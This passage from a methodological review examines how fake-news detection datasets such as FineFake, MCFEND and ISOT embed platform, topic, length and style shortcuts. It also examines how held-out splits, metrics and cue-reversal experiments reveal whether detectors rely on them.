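FineFake, the English data set that Chen and colleagues used, reflects the same kind of choice. To build it, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected claims from Snopes articles and followed the links in each article to other sites. Some links led to Twitter and Reddit, and others to news organisations and public bodies such as CNN, AP News and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Five annotators then labelled every item as real or fake, using Snopes as a reference.

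Chen and colleagues report these fake rates for the result:

| Platform | Fake rate | Topic | Fake rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 1.1% | Health | 42.8% |
| AP News | 9.3% | Conflict | 49.7% |
| CNN | 10.3% | Politics | 51.9% |
| Washington Post | 32.3% | Business | 52.1% |
| Twitter | 62.1% | Entertainment | 58.9% |
| Snopes | 67.3% | Uncategorised | 60.2% |
| Reddit | 76.3% | Society | 63.7% |

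Platforms differ by 75 percentage points and topics by 21, so platform could be a much stronger shortcut in these data. The gap between known and unknown authors is even smaller, and it has opposite signs in the English and Chinese data.

CNN's rate in the table covers only CNN articles that Snopes linked to while investigating a claim, and fact-checkers look for dubious claims because, as Thibault and colleagues point out, they can't check everything. The table therefore doesn't rank outlets by honesty, and CNN's rate doesn't mean that a tenth of everything it publishes is fake.

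A short calculation shows how much this choice can matter. The odds that an item in the data is fake are the odds on the platform itself, multiplied by how much more likely a fake item is than a real one to enter the data:

$$\frac{P(\text{fake}\mid\text{in data})}{P(\text{real}\mid\text{in data})}=\frac{P(\text{fake})}{P(\text{real})}\times\frac{P(\text{in data}\mid\text{fake})}{P(\text{in data}\mid\text{real})}.$$

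Suppose 5% of the posts on a forum are fake, which is odds of 1 to 19. If a fake post is 40 times as likely as a real one to catch a fact-checker's attention, the odds in the data become 40 to 19, a fake rate of 68%. Suppose 5% of the articles on a news site are also fake, but fact-checkers mostly link to its articles as evidence, so a fake article is only twice as likely as a real one to enter the data. The site's fake rate in the data is then about 10%. Although the two sites are equally reliable, their fake rates in the data would differ by about as much as those of Snopes and CNN in the table.

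Reddit and CNN surely differ in reliability, so part of the gap between their rates of fake items may be real. But the data can't show how large that part is, because nobody recorded each item's chance of being included. The dataset's makers also chose the news sites for their credibility, so the low rates there partly reflect a judgement made before any article was labelled.

FineFake's topics also come from Snopes. FineFake sorts Snopes's tags into six groups and gives an article from another site the topic of the Snopes page that linked to it. It puts "Immigration" and "Law Enforcement" under business, "Viral Phenomena" under conflict, and "Climate Change" and "Weddings" under society. The fake rate for "business" therefore includes articles on immigration and law enforcement, so it doesn't exactly measure how much business news is fake.

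### Two counts of the same data set

Two papers also give different English figures for FineFake. Zhou and colleagues, who made the dataset, count 10,507 real and 6,402 fake items, while Chen and colleagues count 7,502 real and 9,407 fake. Both totals are 16,909, so Chen and colleagues count 3,005 more items as fake.

The dataset's original paper and the later paper both report a fake rate of 67.3% for items from Snopes itself, but their figures for social media differ widely. The original paper reports 1,105 fakes among 5,000 posts, or 22%, whereas the later paper reports 62% for Twitter and 76% for Reddit. No mixture of those two rates can produce 22%. A simple swap of the labels doesn't explain the difference either, because it would turn 22% into 78%, which is higher than both rates. The original paper's fake rate for official news, 5%, is also lower than the later paper's figures for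 AP News, CNN and the Washington Post.

Neither paper explains the difference, so it is unclear which count is right. The makers' own experiments indirectly favour the later figure. When they trained a detector on one platform and tested it on another, it was right about 62% of the time between Reddit and Snopes but only 28% to 33% of the time between Reddit and CNN. This suggests that Reddit resembles Snopes, which is mostly fake by both counts. The experiments don't cover Twitter, and only a recount of the published files would settle the question.

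The choice of count affects the ranking of topics as well as the totals. Entertainment has the lowest fake rate of the six topics in the makers' count, at 32%, but the second highest in the later count, at 59%. The two counts would therefore lead to opposite predictions about whether a detector would tend to label entertainment items as fake. In both counts, however, official news has a low fake rate and Snopes a high one.

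### Three sources of Chinese labels

Chen and colleagues' Chinese data come from MCFEND and Weibo-21, which MCFEND already contains. In *MCFEND*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) combined items from three sources, each with its own proportion of fake items, so that the collection would not depend on Weibo alone.

| Source of the items | Items | Fake rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Chinese-language fact-checkers | 7,959 | 94.1% |
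| Chinese matches for labelled English news | 6,702 | 85.7% |
| Weibo-21 | 9,128 | 49.2% |

For the English news, they translated each headline into Chinese, searched Google News for it, and used a similarity program to pick the closest of the top five results. The Chinese article then received the English item's label. This avoids the stiff wording of machine translation, but a search for a false headline can turn up an article that debunks it. The program could pick that article because it covers the same subject, and it would then be labelled fake. Some of the English labels were already doubtful because they came from a browser extension that rates whole websites.

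These steps help to explain the platform figures that Chen and colleagues report for Chinese. In their figures, 49.2% of Weibo items are fake, exactly the share of fakes in Weibo-21. This reflects how many real and fake posts the dataset's makers collected, not how much of what people post on Weibo is fake. Several of the other "platforms" are the fact-checkers' own sites. All items from AFP Fact Check and China Daily's checking service are labelled fake in these data, so a detector could get them all right by recognising the format of a fact-check.

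The remaining platforms are seven Chinese news outlets and portals, including Sohu, Sina and NetEase, with fake rates between 84% and 88%. Seven separate companies are unlikely to be so unreliable and so alike. Their rates are close to the 86% for all the matched articles, probably because these are the sites where the search found its matches. If so, the rates mainly reflect the English data sets from which the labels came.

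Topic and platform are also correlated here. Topics with many items from Weibo will have a fake rate nearer to 50%, and those with many items from fact-checkers will have one nearer to 94%. The rates for Chinese topics range from 44% for finance to 96% for international news and conflict, and some of that variation may be due to the items' sources rather than their subjects. Removing only a detector's reliance on topic could therefore leave the platform shortcut intact.

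### From an available cue to one that a detector uses

The published counts for FineFake give a rough estimate of how accurate a detector could be using only the type of platform an item came from (Snopes, social media or an official site). A rule that gave each item the more common label for its platform type would be right on 13,115 of the 16,909 items, or 78%, according to the counts in the FineFake paper. The best detector in that paper, which used text, images and a database of background knowledge, was right 80% of the time. Using Chen and colleagues' counts, the rule would be right between 67% and 75% of the time, depending on how the social media posts divide between Twitter and Reddit. Their fine-tuned BERT scored 77%.

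The figures do not establish that these detectors have learned little besides the platform, because two classifiers with the same accuracy can be right about different items. A detector that relied on platform would make most of its mistakes on real Reddit posts and fake CNN articles, while an equally accurate one that relied on content could spread its mistakes evenly. An audit shows that a cue is available and how well it predicts the label, but not whether a particular detector uses it.

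A detector can use a cue in the metadata only if its input also reflects that cue. ISOT's subject field predicts the label perfectly, but a detector that never receives the field can't use it. In FineFake, official articles average 813 words, compared with 14 for social media posts and 19 for Snopes claims, so a detector can separate official news from the rest by length alone.

Unlike most auditors, Verma could look up which word weights pushed an article towards "fake", which is evidence about what his main detector uses. BERT has no comparable list of word weights. Even in Verma's detector, a weight on "said" shows only that the word matters, and explaining why requires knowing how Reuters reporters write.

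To find out whether a detector depends on a cue, researchers have to break the cue's link with the label. They can test the detector on material where the link no longer holds, or change the cue in an item without changing the claim and see whether the detector's verdict changes.

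## Tests on topics, events and platforms not seen in training

In a held-out test, a detector judges items from events, topics, platforms or data sets that it never saw in training. To set up the test, the researcher puts all the items from each group in either the training set or the test set. If every post about Paul Walker's death is in the training set, a detector that has learned to answer "true" whenever a post names him gains nothing from that rule in the test.

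Researchers then compare the held-out score with the same detector's score on a random split. A large gap suggests that the detector relied on something particular to the training groups. But the groups usually differ in several ways, including the share of items that are fake, so a gap can have other causes. It also helps to compare the held-out score with the score from giving every item the same label, such as "fake".

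### New events

Wu and Hooi tested eight published detectors both ways on Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME, and averaged 20 runs of each. Four detectors use the way a post spreads, and the other four are fine-tuned language models such as BERT. The table gives the range of their accuracies.

| Data set | Same events in training and test | Different events |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
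| Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
| PHEME | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

Twitter15 has four labels that are almost equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best score on it drops from 64 points above guessing to 18 points above. Because the labels are so balanced, a change in their proportions is less likely to explain the drop than in most held-out tests, although splitting the data by event can still upset the balance. The PHEME figures also come from very few events.

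A much simpler classifier did better on the two Twitter collections. It averages the word counts of a post and its comments and feeds the averages to a small neural network. It was right 49% of the time on new events in Twitter15, compared with 43% for the best of the eight detectors. Wu and Hooi take this as a sign that large models suffer most when the cues they learned from particular events stop working.

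Separating events between the training and test data removes only one kind of shortcut. A detector can still use how a post spread, and Wu and Hooi's random forest beat all eight detectors on the Twitter collections with that information alone. A detector may also use the author as a shortcut. Most accounts in Twitter15 posted items with only one label, so an account that appears in both the training and test data can reveal the label even when the events differ.

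A detector can use the same shortcuts on two similar data sets, so good transfer between them is weak evidence that it has learned anything about truth. Wu and Hooi trained detectors on Twitter15 and tested them on Twitter16, and then the reverse, after removing shared events. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was right 41% and 42% of the time. It had scored 38% on new events within each collection, so changing the data set as well did not lower its accuracy further. The two collections use the same labelling scheme and draw on some of the same older sources.

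### New topics and a new fake rate

Verma split ISOT by topic, using its subject field. He trained detectors on Reuters articles marked "politicsNews" and fake articles marked "News", "politics" or "left-news", then tested them on Reuters articles marked "worldnews" and fake articles marked "Government News", "US_News" or "Middle-east". His best detector based on word counts had an F1 of 0.9905 on a random split and 0.8067 on the new topics, but the share of fake articles also fell, from 46% to 12%.

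Error rates within each class do not depend on the proportion of fakes, so they help separate the effect of new topics from the effect of a different proportion of fakes. Verma's published figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged 0.6% of real articles on the random split and 5.5% on the new topics, and that the share of fakes it missed rose from 1.2% to 5.0%. The detector got worse, but by much less than the fall in F1 suggests.

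To restore the original fake rate, Verma kept all the fake test articles and drew 20 random samples of the real ones. He calls the average F1 of the detector's original answers over these samples, here 0.943, the prior-matched F1. ("Prior" is a statistician's term for the fake rate before anyone looks at an article.)

He also reports average precision, which uses the detector's scores instead of its yes-or-no answers. The program sorts the articles from the most to the least suspicious. At each fake article, it calculates the share of articles down to that point that are fake, and then it averages these shares:

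$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{F}\sum_{k\,:\,\text{article }k\text{ is fake}}\frac{\text{fakes among the first }k\text{ articles}}{k},$$

where $F$ is the number of fake articles. If the sorted order is fake, fake, real, fake, real, the average precision is $(1+1+\tfrac{3}{4})/3 = 0.92$. A perfect order gives 1. The cut-off score above which the detector answers "fake" plays no part.

Average precision depends somewhat on the fake rate, although Verma also treats it as unaffected. A random order has an average precision roughly equal to the fake rate, so it would score about 0.46 on his random split and 0.12 on the new topics. The effect is small for a detector that makes very few ranking errors. By a rough calculation, the change in fake rate alone would lower his word-count detector's score from 0.9995 to about 0.997. The actual score was 0.948, so nearly all of the drop comes from worse ranking.

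A related measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), does not depend on the fake rate. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake article a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table compares Verma's word-count detector with a DistilBERT model he fine-tuned on the same articles.

| Measure | Word counts, random split | Word counts, new topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new topics |
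|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.991 | 0.807 | 0.999 | 0.259 |
| F1 with the best possible cut-off | 0.992 | 0.889 | 1.000 | 0.802 |
| Prior-matched F1 | 0.991 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.689 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.871 |
| AUC | 0.9995 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.965 |

DistilBERT was slightly better on the random split and far worse on the new topics, where it labeled about 77% of the real articles as fake. Labeling every article as fake would have given an F1 of 0.21 there, not much below DistilBERT's 0.26.

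Yet DistilBERT's AUC was still 0.965, so it usually scored a fake article above a real one. Its main problem was that nearly every article scored above its cut-off. With the best possible cut-off, its F1 would have been 0.80, but finding that cut-off requires labelled articles on the new topics, which a developer may not have. Prior-matched F1 keeps the old cut-off, so DistilBERT's 0.689 reflects both a bad cut-off and poorer ranking. AUC measures only the ranking, and DistilBERT's AUC also fell more than the word-count detector's did.

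Verma concludes that a more powerful model simply fits the publisher's style more closely. The result is consistent with Wu and Hooi's, but it comes from one model with standard settings, which might do better if trained differently. It did hold across five runs with different random starting points. DistilBERT's F1 on the new topics averaged 0.26, and its average precision was below the word-count detector's in every run.

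Verma acknowledges that the subject labels do not isolate topic. They also reflect which section or site an article came from and when it was collected, so topic, source and collection date all changed together. The real articles in both parts came from Reuters, which made the test easier in one respect. A detector could still get many of them right by recognising the agency's style, which may be why the ranking held up so well.

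### Why validation gave no warning

Developers normally set aside part of the labelled data, called a validation set, to choose between versions of a detector before the final test. In the new-topic experiment, DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995 on the validation set but 0.259 on the test set. The validation score was slightly higher than its validation score on the random split, and it averaged 0.9999 in the five repeat runs.

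The validation articles came from the training topics because no labelled articles on the new topics were available. They therefore contained the same shortcuts as the training data, and a detector that relied on those shortcuts scored well on them. A larger validation set drawn from the same topics would have had the same flaw.

Developers usually choose the detector with the higher validation score, which here would have been DistilBERT, even though the word-count detector did far better on the new topics. To detect this problem during validation, a developer has to build the validation set from groups that are absent from training, for instance by holding back one topic for validation and another for the final test.

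### Later dates and new publishers

Researchers often train detectors on older articles and test them on newer ones to imitate real use. When Verma did this with ISOT, performance barely changed. The word-count detector's prior-matched F1 was 0.991, the same as on the random split, and DistilBERT's ordinary F1 was 0.992. The word-count detector's average precision fell to 0.996, about the drop that the test set's lower fake rate alone would produce.

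The likely reason is that the publishers stayed the same. Most of the corpus dates from 2016 and 2017, when Reuters and the flagged sites hardly changed their styles. A detector that recognised those styles in the older articles could still recognise them in the newer ones. A chronological test can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut weakens over time.

In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) found a similar pattern in a much more varied collection. Their benchmark separates training from test data in six ways: by time, event, topic, publisher, political bias and type of misinformation. Their baseline detector performed particularly poorly on new classes of publisher, but did better than they expected on articles by the same publishers from different years. It also did worse on publishers with few articles.

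The benchmark labels each article with its publisher's rating, so it can't measure how well a detector recognises individual false stories. Its results do suggest that a detector trained on such ratings learns a good deal about particular publishers. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues had already reached this conclusion in their 2021 study of hidden biases in unreliable-news data. According to Verhoeven and colleagues, that study found that detectors fitted publishers' quirks more than the content of articles, especially where the labels came from publisher ratings.

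In some data, performance does fall quickly on future events, as in earlier work by Horne and colleagues that Verhoeven and colleagues cite. A detector may keep performing well for a year or two because the publishers stay the same, but new events bring new names and claims, and the publishers eventually change too.

### New platforms

Zhou and colleagues, who made FineFake, trained a text-and-image detector on one platform and tested it on another. The table gives its accuracy. The last row shows the accuracy of always answering "fake" or always answering "real", whichever is higher. That row uses Chen and colleagues' fake rates for FineFake and assumes that the test items had the same fake rate as the rest of their platform. Chen and colleagues' rate for social media conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' own count.

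| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on CNN | Tested on Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 79.3% | 28.3% | 61.8% |
| CNN | 32.7% | 81.0% | 33.3% |
| Snopes | 62.8% | 28.0% | 65.7% |
| Best constant answer | 76% ("fake") | 90% ("real") | 67% ("fake") |

The Reddit-trained detector was right on only 28% of CNN articles, and it may have been repeating the proportion of fake items it saw in training. A detector whose answers had no connection with the truth would have to call about 77% of the CNN articles fake to get that score, which is almost exactly the fake rate on Reddit. The detector trained on CNN was right on about 33% of Snopes items, the same score it would get by always answering "real".

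These figures are consistent with a detector that carries over the fake rate of its training platform and learns little else, but it could also have learned cues whose link to fake news reverses on the new platform. Even on familiar platforms, the detector was barely better than always giving the same answer on Reddit, and it was worse than that on CNN and Snopes. The fall from about 80% to about 30% therefore reflects the reversal in fake rates at least as much as any loss of ability to tell fake news from real.

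Changing the topic reduced accuracy less. When the same detector was trained on one topic (politics, entertainment or conflict) and tested on another, its accuracy was 1 to 20 points lower than that of a detector trained on the test topic. This fits the much smaller differences in fake rate between topics.

A good held-out score can be just as misleading. Zhou and colleagues also trained five detectors on four topics from official news sites and tested them on entertainment news from the same sites. All five scored between 94.5% and 94.8% accuracy. FineFake's makers report that 95% of its official news is real, so a detector that always answered "real" would probably have scored about the same.

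Li and colleagues tested BERT-EMO, a detector trained on Weibo posts, on Chinese-language items that a government-backed fact-checking site had collected from many platforms. BERT-EMO combines the text of a post with the emotions in the post and its comments. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.943 on Weibo posts to 0.470 on the fact-checking site's items.

The fall in macro-F1 from 0.943 to 0.470 makes the detector's decline look larger than it was. Li and colleagues describe the new test set as 817 fake items. If there are no real items, the F1 for the real class is zero as soon as the detector makes one mistake, so macro-F1 can't exceed 0.5. The detector missed 35% of the fakes, which would give a macro-F1 of 0.39 rather than the reported 0.470, so the set may have contained some real items. The clearer finding is that the detector caught 65% of fakes from new sources, which is poor given its high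 score on Weibo, but a smaller drop than the macro-F1 scores suggest.

Li and colleagues then tested six Weibo-trained detectors on all three parts of MCFEND. The table gives the accuracy of three of them.

| Detector | Weibo posts | Fact-checkers' items | Chinese matches for English news |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82% | 83% | 45% |
| RoBERTa | 88% | 12% | 76% |
| BERT-EMO | 94% | 57% | 34% |
| Always "fake" | 49% | 94% | 86% |

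BERT and RoBERTa are closely related models that were trained on the same data and scored similarly on Weibo. On the fact-checkers' items, however, BERT was right 83% of the time and RoBERTa 12%. Nearly all of these items are fake, so RoBERTa must have labelled most of them real. The training data apparently did little to determine how a detector would treat such unfamiliar material, so one model's test results may be a poor guide to how a similar model will perform.

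Training on all three sources raised accuracy on the fact-checkers' items to between 89% and 94%, but macro-F1 was still only 0.51 to 0.56, compared with 0.48 for always answering "fake". The detectors had learned that these items are mostly fake, but not much about which ones are real. Only 473 of the 7,959 items are real, which gives any detector little chance to learn the difference. Some of the poor performance on new sources is therefore due to the test material.

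Li and colleagues also argue that more varied training helps with sources that are still unseen. When they added the fact-checkers' items to the Weibo training data, BERT-EMO's accuracy on the matched English news rose from 34% to 60%. However, the addition also raised the share of fake items in the training data from 49% to 70%. Because 86% of the matched news is fake, a detector could improve its accuracy there just by labelling more items fake. Macro-F1 also rose, from 0.29 to 0.43, but labelling every item fake would give 0.46.

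These failures matter less if each platform trains its own detector. *Enhancing Rumor Detection Methods with Propagation Structure Infused Language Model* (2025) calls the aim of one model for every platform "relatively meaningless" in practice, because platforms have different users and recommendation algorithms. That is reasonable for a large platform with plenty of its own labelled posts, but a new platform doesn't have enough of them, and a fact-checking service has to judge items from everywhere. Even a detector built for a single platform will face new events every day.

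### New data sets

Moving to a different data set usually changes the topic, the publishers and the labelling method together. Verma trained three detectors on all of ISOT and tested them on 1,267 claims from LIAR, a collection of political statements that PolitiFact checked. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. All three were less accurate than always answering "real", which would be right 56% of the time.

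This test was harsh because the LIAR claims average 18 words and the ISOT articles about 415, so the detectors faced an unfamiliar format as well as new sources. Thibault and colleagues also found that many short claims are impossible to judge from their text alone, so even a detector that used no shortcuts might have done badly. Still, the result shows that near-perfect scores on ISOT can't be relied on to predict accuracy on claims from elsewhere.

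Xiao and Mayer ran a test that stayed closer to the original format. They took a published neural-network detector that was right 99.5% of the time on ISOT and gave it excerpts from 100 new Reuters articles and 100 new *New York Times* articles, all true and all from May 2023. It was right about 73% of the Reuters excerpts and 67% of the *Times* excerpts, a difference small enough to be chance. (The error rates in the same table do not fit these accuracies, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

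Detection was poor on the new Reuters articles, even though Reuters had supplied all the real articles in the training data and a detector could have recognised its style. These were published some years later, covered science and entertainment as well as politics, and were excerpts of no more than 300 words. The stability that Verma found over a short period evidently has limits, though the excerpts' length and subjects may also have contributed to the poor results.

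Other recent tests found smaller losses. *FakeZero* (2025) cites earlier comparisons in which models trained only on news articles lost up to eight points of F1 on social media posts. *E-CaTCH* (2025) reports that a detector that groups posts by event and combines their text and images stayed accurate on data sets it was not trained on. After training on Fakeddit, a collection from Reddit, it was right 88% of the time on two other sets, one about India and one about COVID-19. When trained on those sets and tested on Fakeddit, it was right 89% of the time or slightly more.

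This is the best evidence here that transfer can work, and the paper attributes it to how the detector handles events and images. However, the result comes from the detector's own developers, and accuracy alone can't show how much the detector learned. On a test set where 88% of items share one label, a detector that always gave that label would score 88%. Average precision or per-class error rates would make the result much easier to interpret.

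Another option is to use models that need no fine-tuning. *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (2025) tested detectors on new events, on Reddit after training on Twitter, on a different data set and on later posts. These changes had little effect on RAEmoLLM, one of the models compared, which does not need fine-tuning. This is to be expected, because its weights were never adjusted to the training labels and so could not absorb that data set's shortcuts. It may still have biases of its own, and a model's scores can be low even when they are stable.

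### Which change caused the fall

A drop in accuracy on a held-out test shows that something the detector relied on stopped working, but not what. The share of fake items, the length of the items and the writing style all differ between Reddit and CNN. Some of what fails to transfer may be real knowledge rather than a shortcut. A detector trained on health posts might learn which medical claims are false and still fail on a story about a bank, because that knowledge doesn't apply.

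Holding a factor constant, as Verma did with the fake rate, helps narrow down why detectors do worse on new data. According to Verhoeven and colleagues, Hoy and Koulouri kept the topic or the time period the same, and detectors still did worse on similar data sets not used in training. This suggests the cause is something in how each data set was made, possibly the choice of publishers, the labelling rules or the format.

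*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026), a study of Urdu news, comes closest to identifying a single cause, article length, for poor accuracy on unseen data. Haroon fine-tuned a multilingual language model on one collection of articles and tested it on another. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones only 35, while in Notri-Fact both kinds average about 160 to 170. The model trained on Ax-to-Grind labelled 99.7% of the Notri-Fact articles fake and was right 50% of the time. When trained on Notri-Fact and tested on Ax-to-Grind, the model was right 77% of the time.

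Haroon concludes that the model had learned to treat long articles as fake. This would explain why it flagged almost everything in a collection of long articles, and why a model trained on articles of similar length transferred better. To check, Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words and retrained the model. Its F1 on Ax-to-Grind barely changed, from 0.929 to 0.922.

That check shows that the model could do well with much less information about length, but not whether the original model relied on length. Some of the difference in length also remained after the cut, because many real articles were already shorter than 50 words.

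Haroon's English results are even harder to explain. Models trained on ISOT and on WELFake, another large collection of news articles, were right only 50% of the time on each other's data. Haroon blames ISOT's reliance on Reuters, but WELFake also includes Reuters articles, so a detector that had learned the agency's style should have got at least those right. The paper also reports macro-F1 scores near 0.005 for models with 50% accuracy on balanced data. The two figures can't both be correct, because the lowest possible macro-F1 at that accuracy is 0.33, so a mistake in preparing the data could be part of the explanation.

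For the Urdu articles, a more direct test would be to take the model trained on shortened articles and test it on Notri-Fact articles cut to the same length. If the model no longer labeled nearly all of them fake, article length would be the most likely cause of the original failure.

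## Experiments that reverse or insert a cue

A held-out test usually changes several things at once. To find out whether a detector relies on a particular cue, researchers can change only that cue within a single data set. They can choose items so that the cue goes with one label in training and the opposite label in testing, or add the cue to items that didn't have it. With a language model that needs no training, they can show the same text under different names.

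### Reversing a cue within one data set

Wan and colleagues used the first method on 16 data sets, including Twitter15 and PHEME. They took at most 1,000 items from each and tested four cues: topic, sentiment (positive or negative), style (subjective or neutral) and perplexity (how poorly the language model GPT-2 predicts a text).

To test for reliance on topic, Wan and colleagues used a program to sort every item into one of eight subjects, then merged the subjects into two groups. The first group was sport, entertainment, business and health, and the second was lifestyle, science, politics and crime. The training set contained only real items from the first group and fake items from the second, and the test set contained only fake items from the first and real items from the second. A detector that has learned to label items by topic group gets every test item wrong, while one that ignores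 topic should do about as well as usual. For comparison, they trained the same detector on a random sample of equal size, which included real and fake items from both groups.

The table shows results for DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. Wan and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained a small classifier on its output. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and test-set sizes.

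| Data set | Test items | Right after random training | Right after reversed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianchi | 57 | 46 (80.7%) | 20 (35.1%) |
| Twitter15 | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 11 (47.8%) |
| PHEME | 64 | 51 (79.7%) | 41 (64.1%) |
| Gossipcop | 34 | 30 (88.2%) | 29 (85.3%) |
| Celebrity | 19 | 12 (63.2%) | 15 (78.9%) |
| Streaming-Misinfo | 45 | 22 (48.9%) | 32 (71.1%) |
| All 16 sets together | 639 | 526 (82.3%) | 466 (72.9%) |

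Accuracy fell on 12 of the 16 sets, stayed the same on two and rose on two.

### How much the small test sets can show

The rise on Celebrity comes from three items. Even if those were the only verdicts that changed, all three would move in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The fall on Twitter15 comes from six items and is borderline. The fall on Tianchi, 26 items out of 57, is far too large to be chance. The problem of small samples is worst in the style test on a data set called COCO, where the test set has only two items and accuracy rose from 50% to 100%.

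Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some results may be due to randomness. To address this, they ran each experiment five times and reported the best run. This doesn't help much, because luck partly determines which of five runs on a small test set scores best.

The result on Streaming-Misinfo is harder to explain. The dataset consists of short factual statements, half of them made false by swapping in a wrong answer, and DeBERTa's accuracy on it was at chance after training on randomly chosen items. Wan and colleagues suggest that a shortcut sometimes happens to agree with the truth, but a cue that is reversed in the test set can't raise accuracy by itself. Choosing items by topic and label may have created some other pattern that held in both the training and test sets.

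Accuracy could also fall because the reversed training set has no fake health stories, while the random sample has some. A detector that has never seen a fake health story could do badly on them without having learned that health stories are real. This lack of examples should leave accuracy near 50% on a balanced test set, while following the cue should push it below 50%. In the topic experiments, accuracy fell below 50% on only three datasets, and only slightly below on Twitter15.

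Perplexity had a much larger effect. When all 16 sets are pooled in the same way, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, and it was below 50% on ten of them. Topic therefore looks like the weaker shortcut, though the test may understate its effect. A group that combines sport with health, or lifestyle with crime, has little common vocabulary for a detector to learn. In a collection of celebrity gossip, "entertainment" and "lifestyle" probably overlap too much for the distinction to be a useful cue.

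### Writing a cue into every item

In their second design, Wan and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, rewrite every item to carry a chosen cue while keeping its claims the same. Each item gets several versions, for example one in simple words and one in complex words, so the researchers can choose which cue goes with which label. In one run, all the fake training items use complex words and all the real ones use simple words, and the test set reverses this. Another run swaps the pairing, and the published figure is the average of the runs. This design also avoids the tiny test sets, because every item can be used in every condition.

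The table gives average accuracy over the 16 data sets. Under "General rewriting", the items differ only in which of three all-purpose rewriting instructions the model followed.

| Cue | BERT | DeBERTa | Mistral (prompted) | Llama 3 (prompted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | 78.1% | 80.2% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| General rewriting | 17.3% | 11.2% | 52.6% | 54.8% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 19.2% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
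| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 6.7% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 6.4% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| Author's age | 73.4% | 74.6% | 54.5% | 53.8% |
| Author's gender | 74.3% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 53.6% |

An accuracy of 7% means that the detector was wrong on 93% of items, so it must have been following the cue almost everywhere. A simple model makes these figures easier to compare. Suppose the cue decides the verdict on a share $w$ of the items, and on the rest the detector uses the content and is right as often as usual, with accuracy $a$. When the cue always points the wrong way, accuracy is

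$$(1-w)\,a.$$

For BERT and word choice, $a$ is 0.781 and the result is 0.070, so $w$ is about 91%. For DeBERTa in the first design, the same calculation gives about 33% for perplexity and 11% for topic over all 16 sets. The DeBERTa figures are rough and may be too high, because missing examples also lower accuracy.

Three debiasing methods, which are supposed to stop a detector from learning irrelevant cues, did little better. Their accuracy was between 7% and 23% with the first four cues. (Wan and colleagues' own remedy, SMF, which rewrites items before training and testing, recovered part of the loss.)

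The rewriting may have changed some of the facts. Human raters judged with 91% accuracy whether two texts described the same fact, but half of the pairs were random mismatches, which are easy to spot. Wan and colleagues also report that one of the general rewriting instructions led the model to add many invented details, so some real items in that condition may no longer have been entirely true. Changing the word choice or tone didn't cause this problem, and those cues had even larger effects.

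Another experiment by Wan and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the detectors learned sentiment. They took DeBERTa detectors trained on items with inserted sentiment and tested them on two ordinary collections of text labelled positive or negative. The detectors' accuracy at telling positive from negative text rose by up to 26.7% during training, although the training data contained only veracity labels.

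Age and gender cues lowered BERT's accuracy by only four or five points, but this is not evidence that detectors make no use of cues about who wrote a post, because the rewritten texts may have barely contained them, leaving the detectors little to learn. Wan and colleagues had three people compare pairs of rewritten texts and pick, for example, the one that seemed to come from the older author. Their answers matched the intended ages and genders scarcely more often than chance, with an average kappa of 0.04 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.90 for tone and word choice. Llama 3 also often refused to rewrite misinformation in the voice of a particular kind of person.

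### A stronger link than real data contain

These experiments show that a detector will use a cue that perfectly separates fake from real items in training. Wan and colleagues found that fake and real items in most of the original data sets had similar distributions of the four cues, so a detector trained on those data in the ordinary way would have gained little by relying on sentiment or topic. The reversal test creates a perfect correlation and then breaks it completely, so it measures how readily a detector picks up a shortcut. A detector already in use may rely on that shortcut much less.

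In one experiment, Wan and colleagues tested the range between these extremes, using DeBERTa and AntiVax, a set of posts about COVID-19 vaccines. They varied the share of training items in which the inserted cue was paired with the same label as in the test. Accuracy rose steeply as the share grew and approached 100% when the pairing matched in every training item. This fits the two-platform example above, in which the best rule switches from content to platform once the link between platform and label is strong enough.

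These experiments can't measure how often cues reverse in real use. Large reversals occur between data sets, such as FakeCovid and CoAID, but they come largely from how researchers collected the items. To estimate the real frequency, researchers would have to track the fake rate of the same topics and sites over time, using randomly sampled posts.

### Why prompted models need a different test

Mistral's and Llama 3's results hardly changed in the second design. These models were prompted and never saw the training items, so a reversal between training and test couldn't mislead them. The experiment therefore doesn't support Wan and colleagues' conclusion that such models are robust to shortcuts and may capture deeper meaning.

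Averaging also hides any fixed bias the models may have. Suppose Llama 3 is always more likely to answer "fake" when the tone is informal. Its accuracy would rise when the fake test items are the informal ones and fall by a similar amount when the real ones are, so the average would barely change. Both models also started at 54% to 59% accuracy, where guessing would score about 50%, so they had very little accuracy to lose.

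The better test for such a model is to change one cue in each text and count how many verdicts change in each direction.

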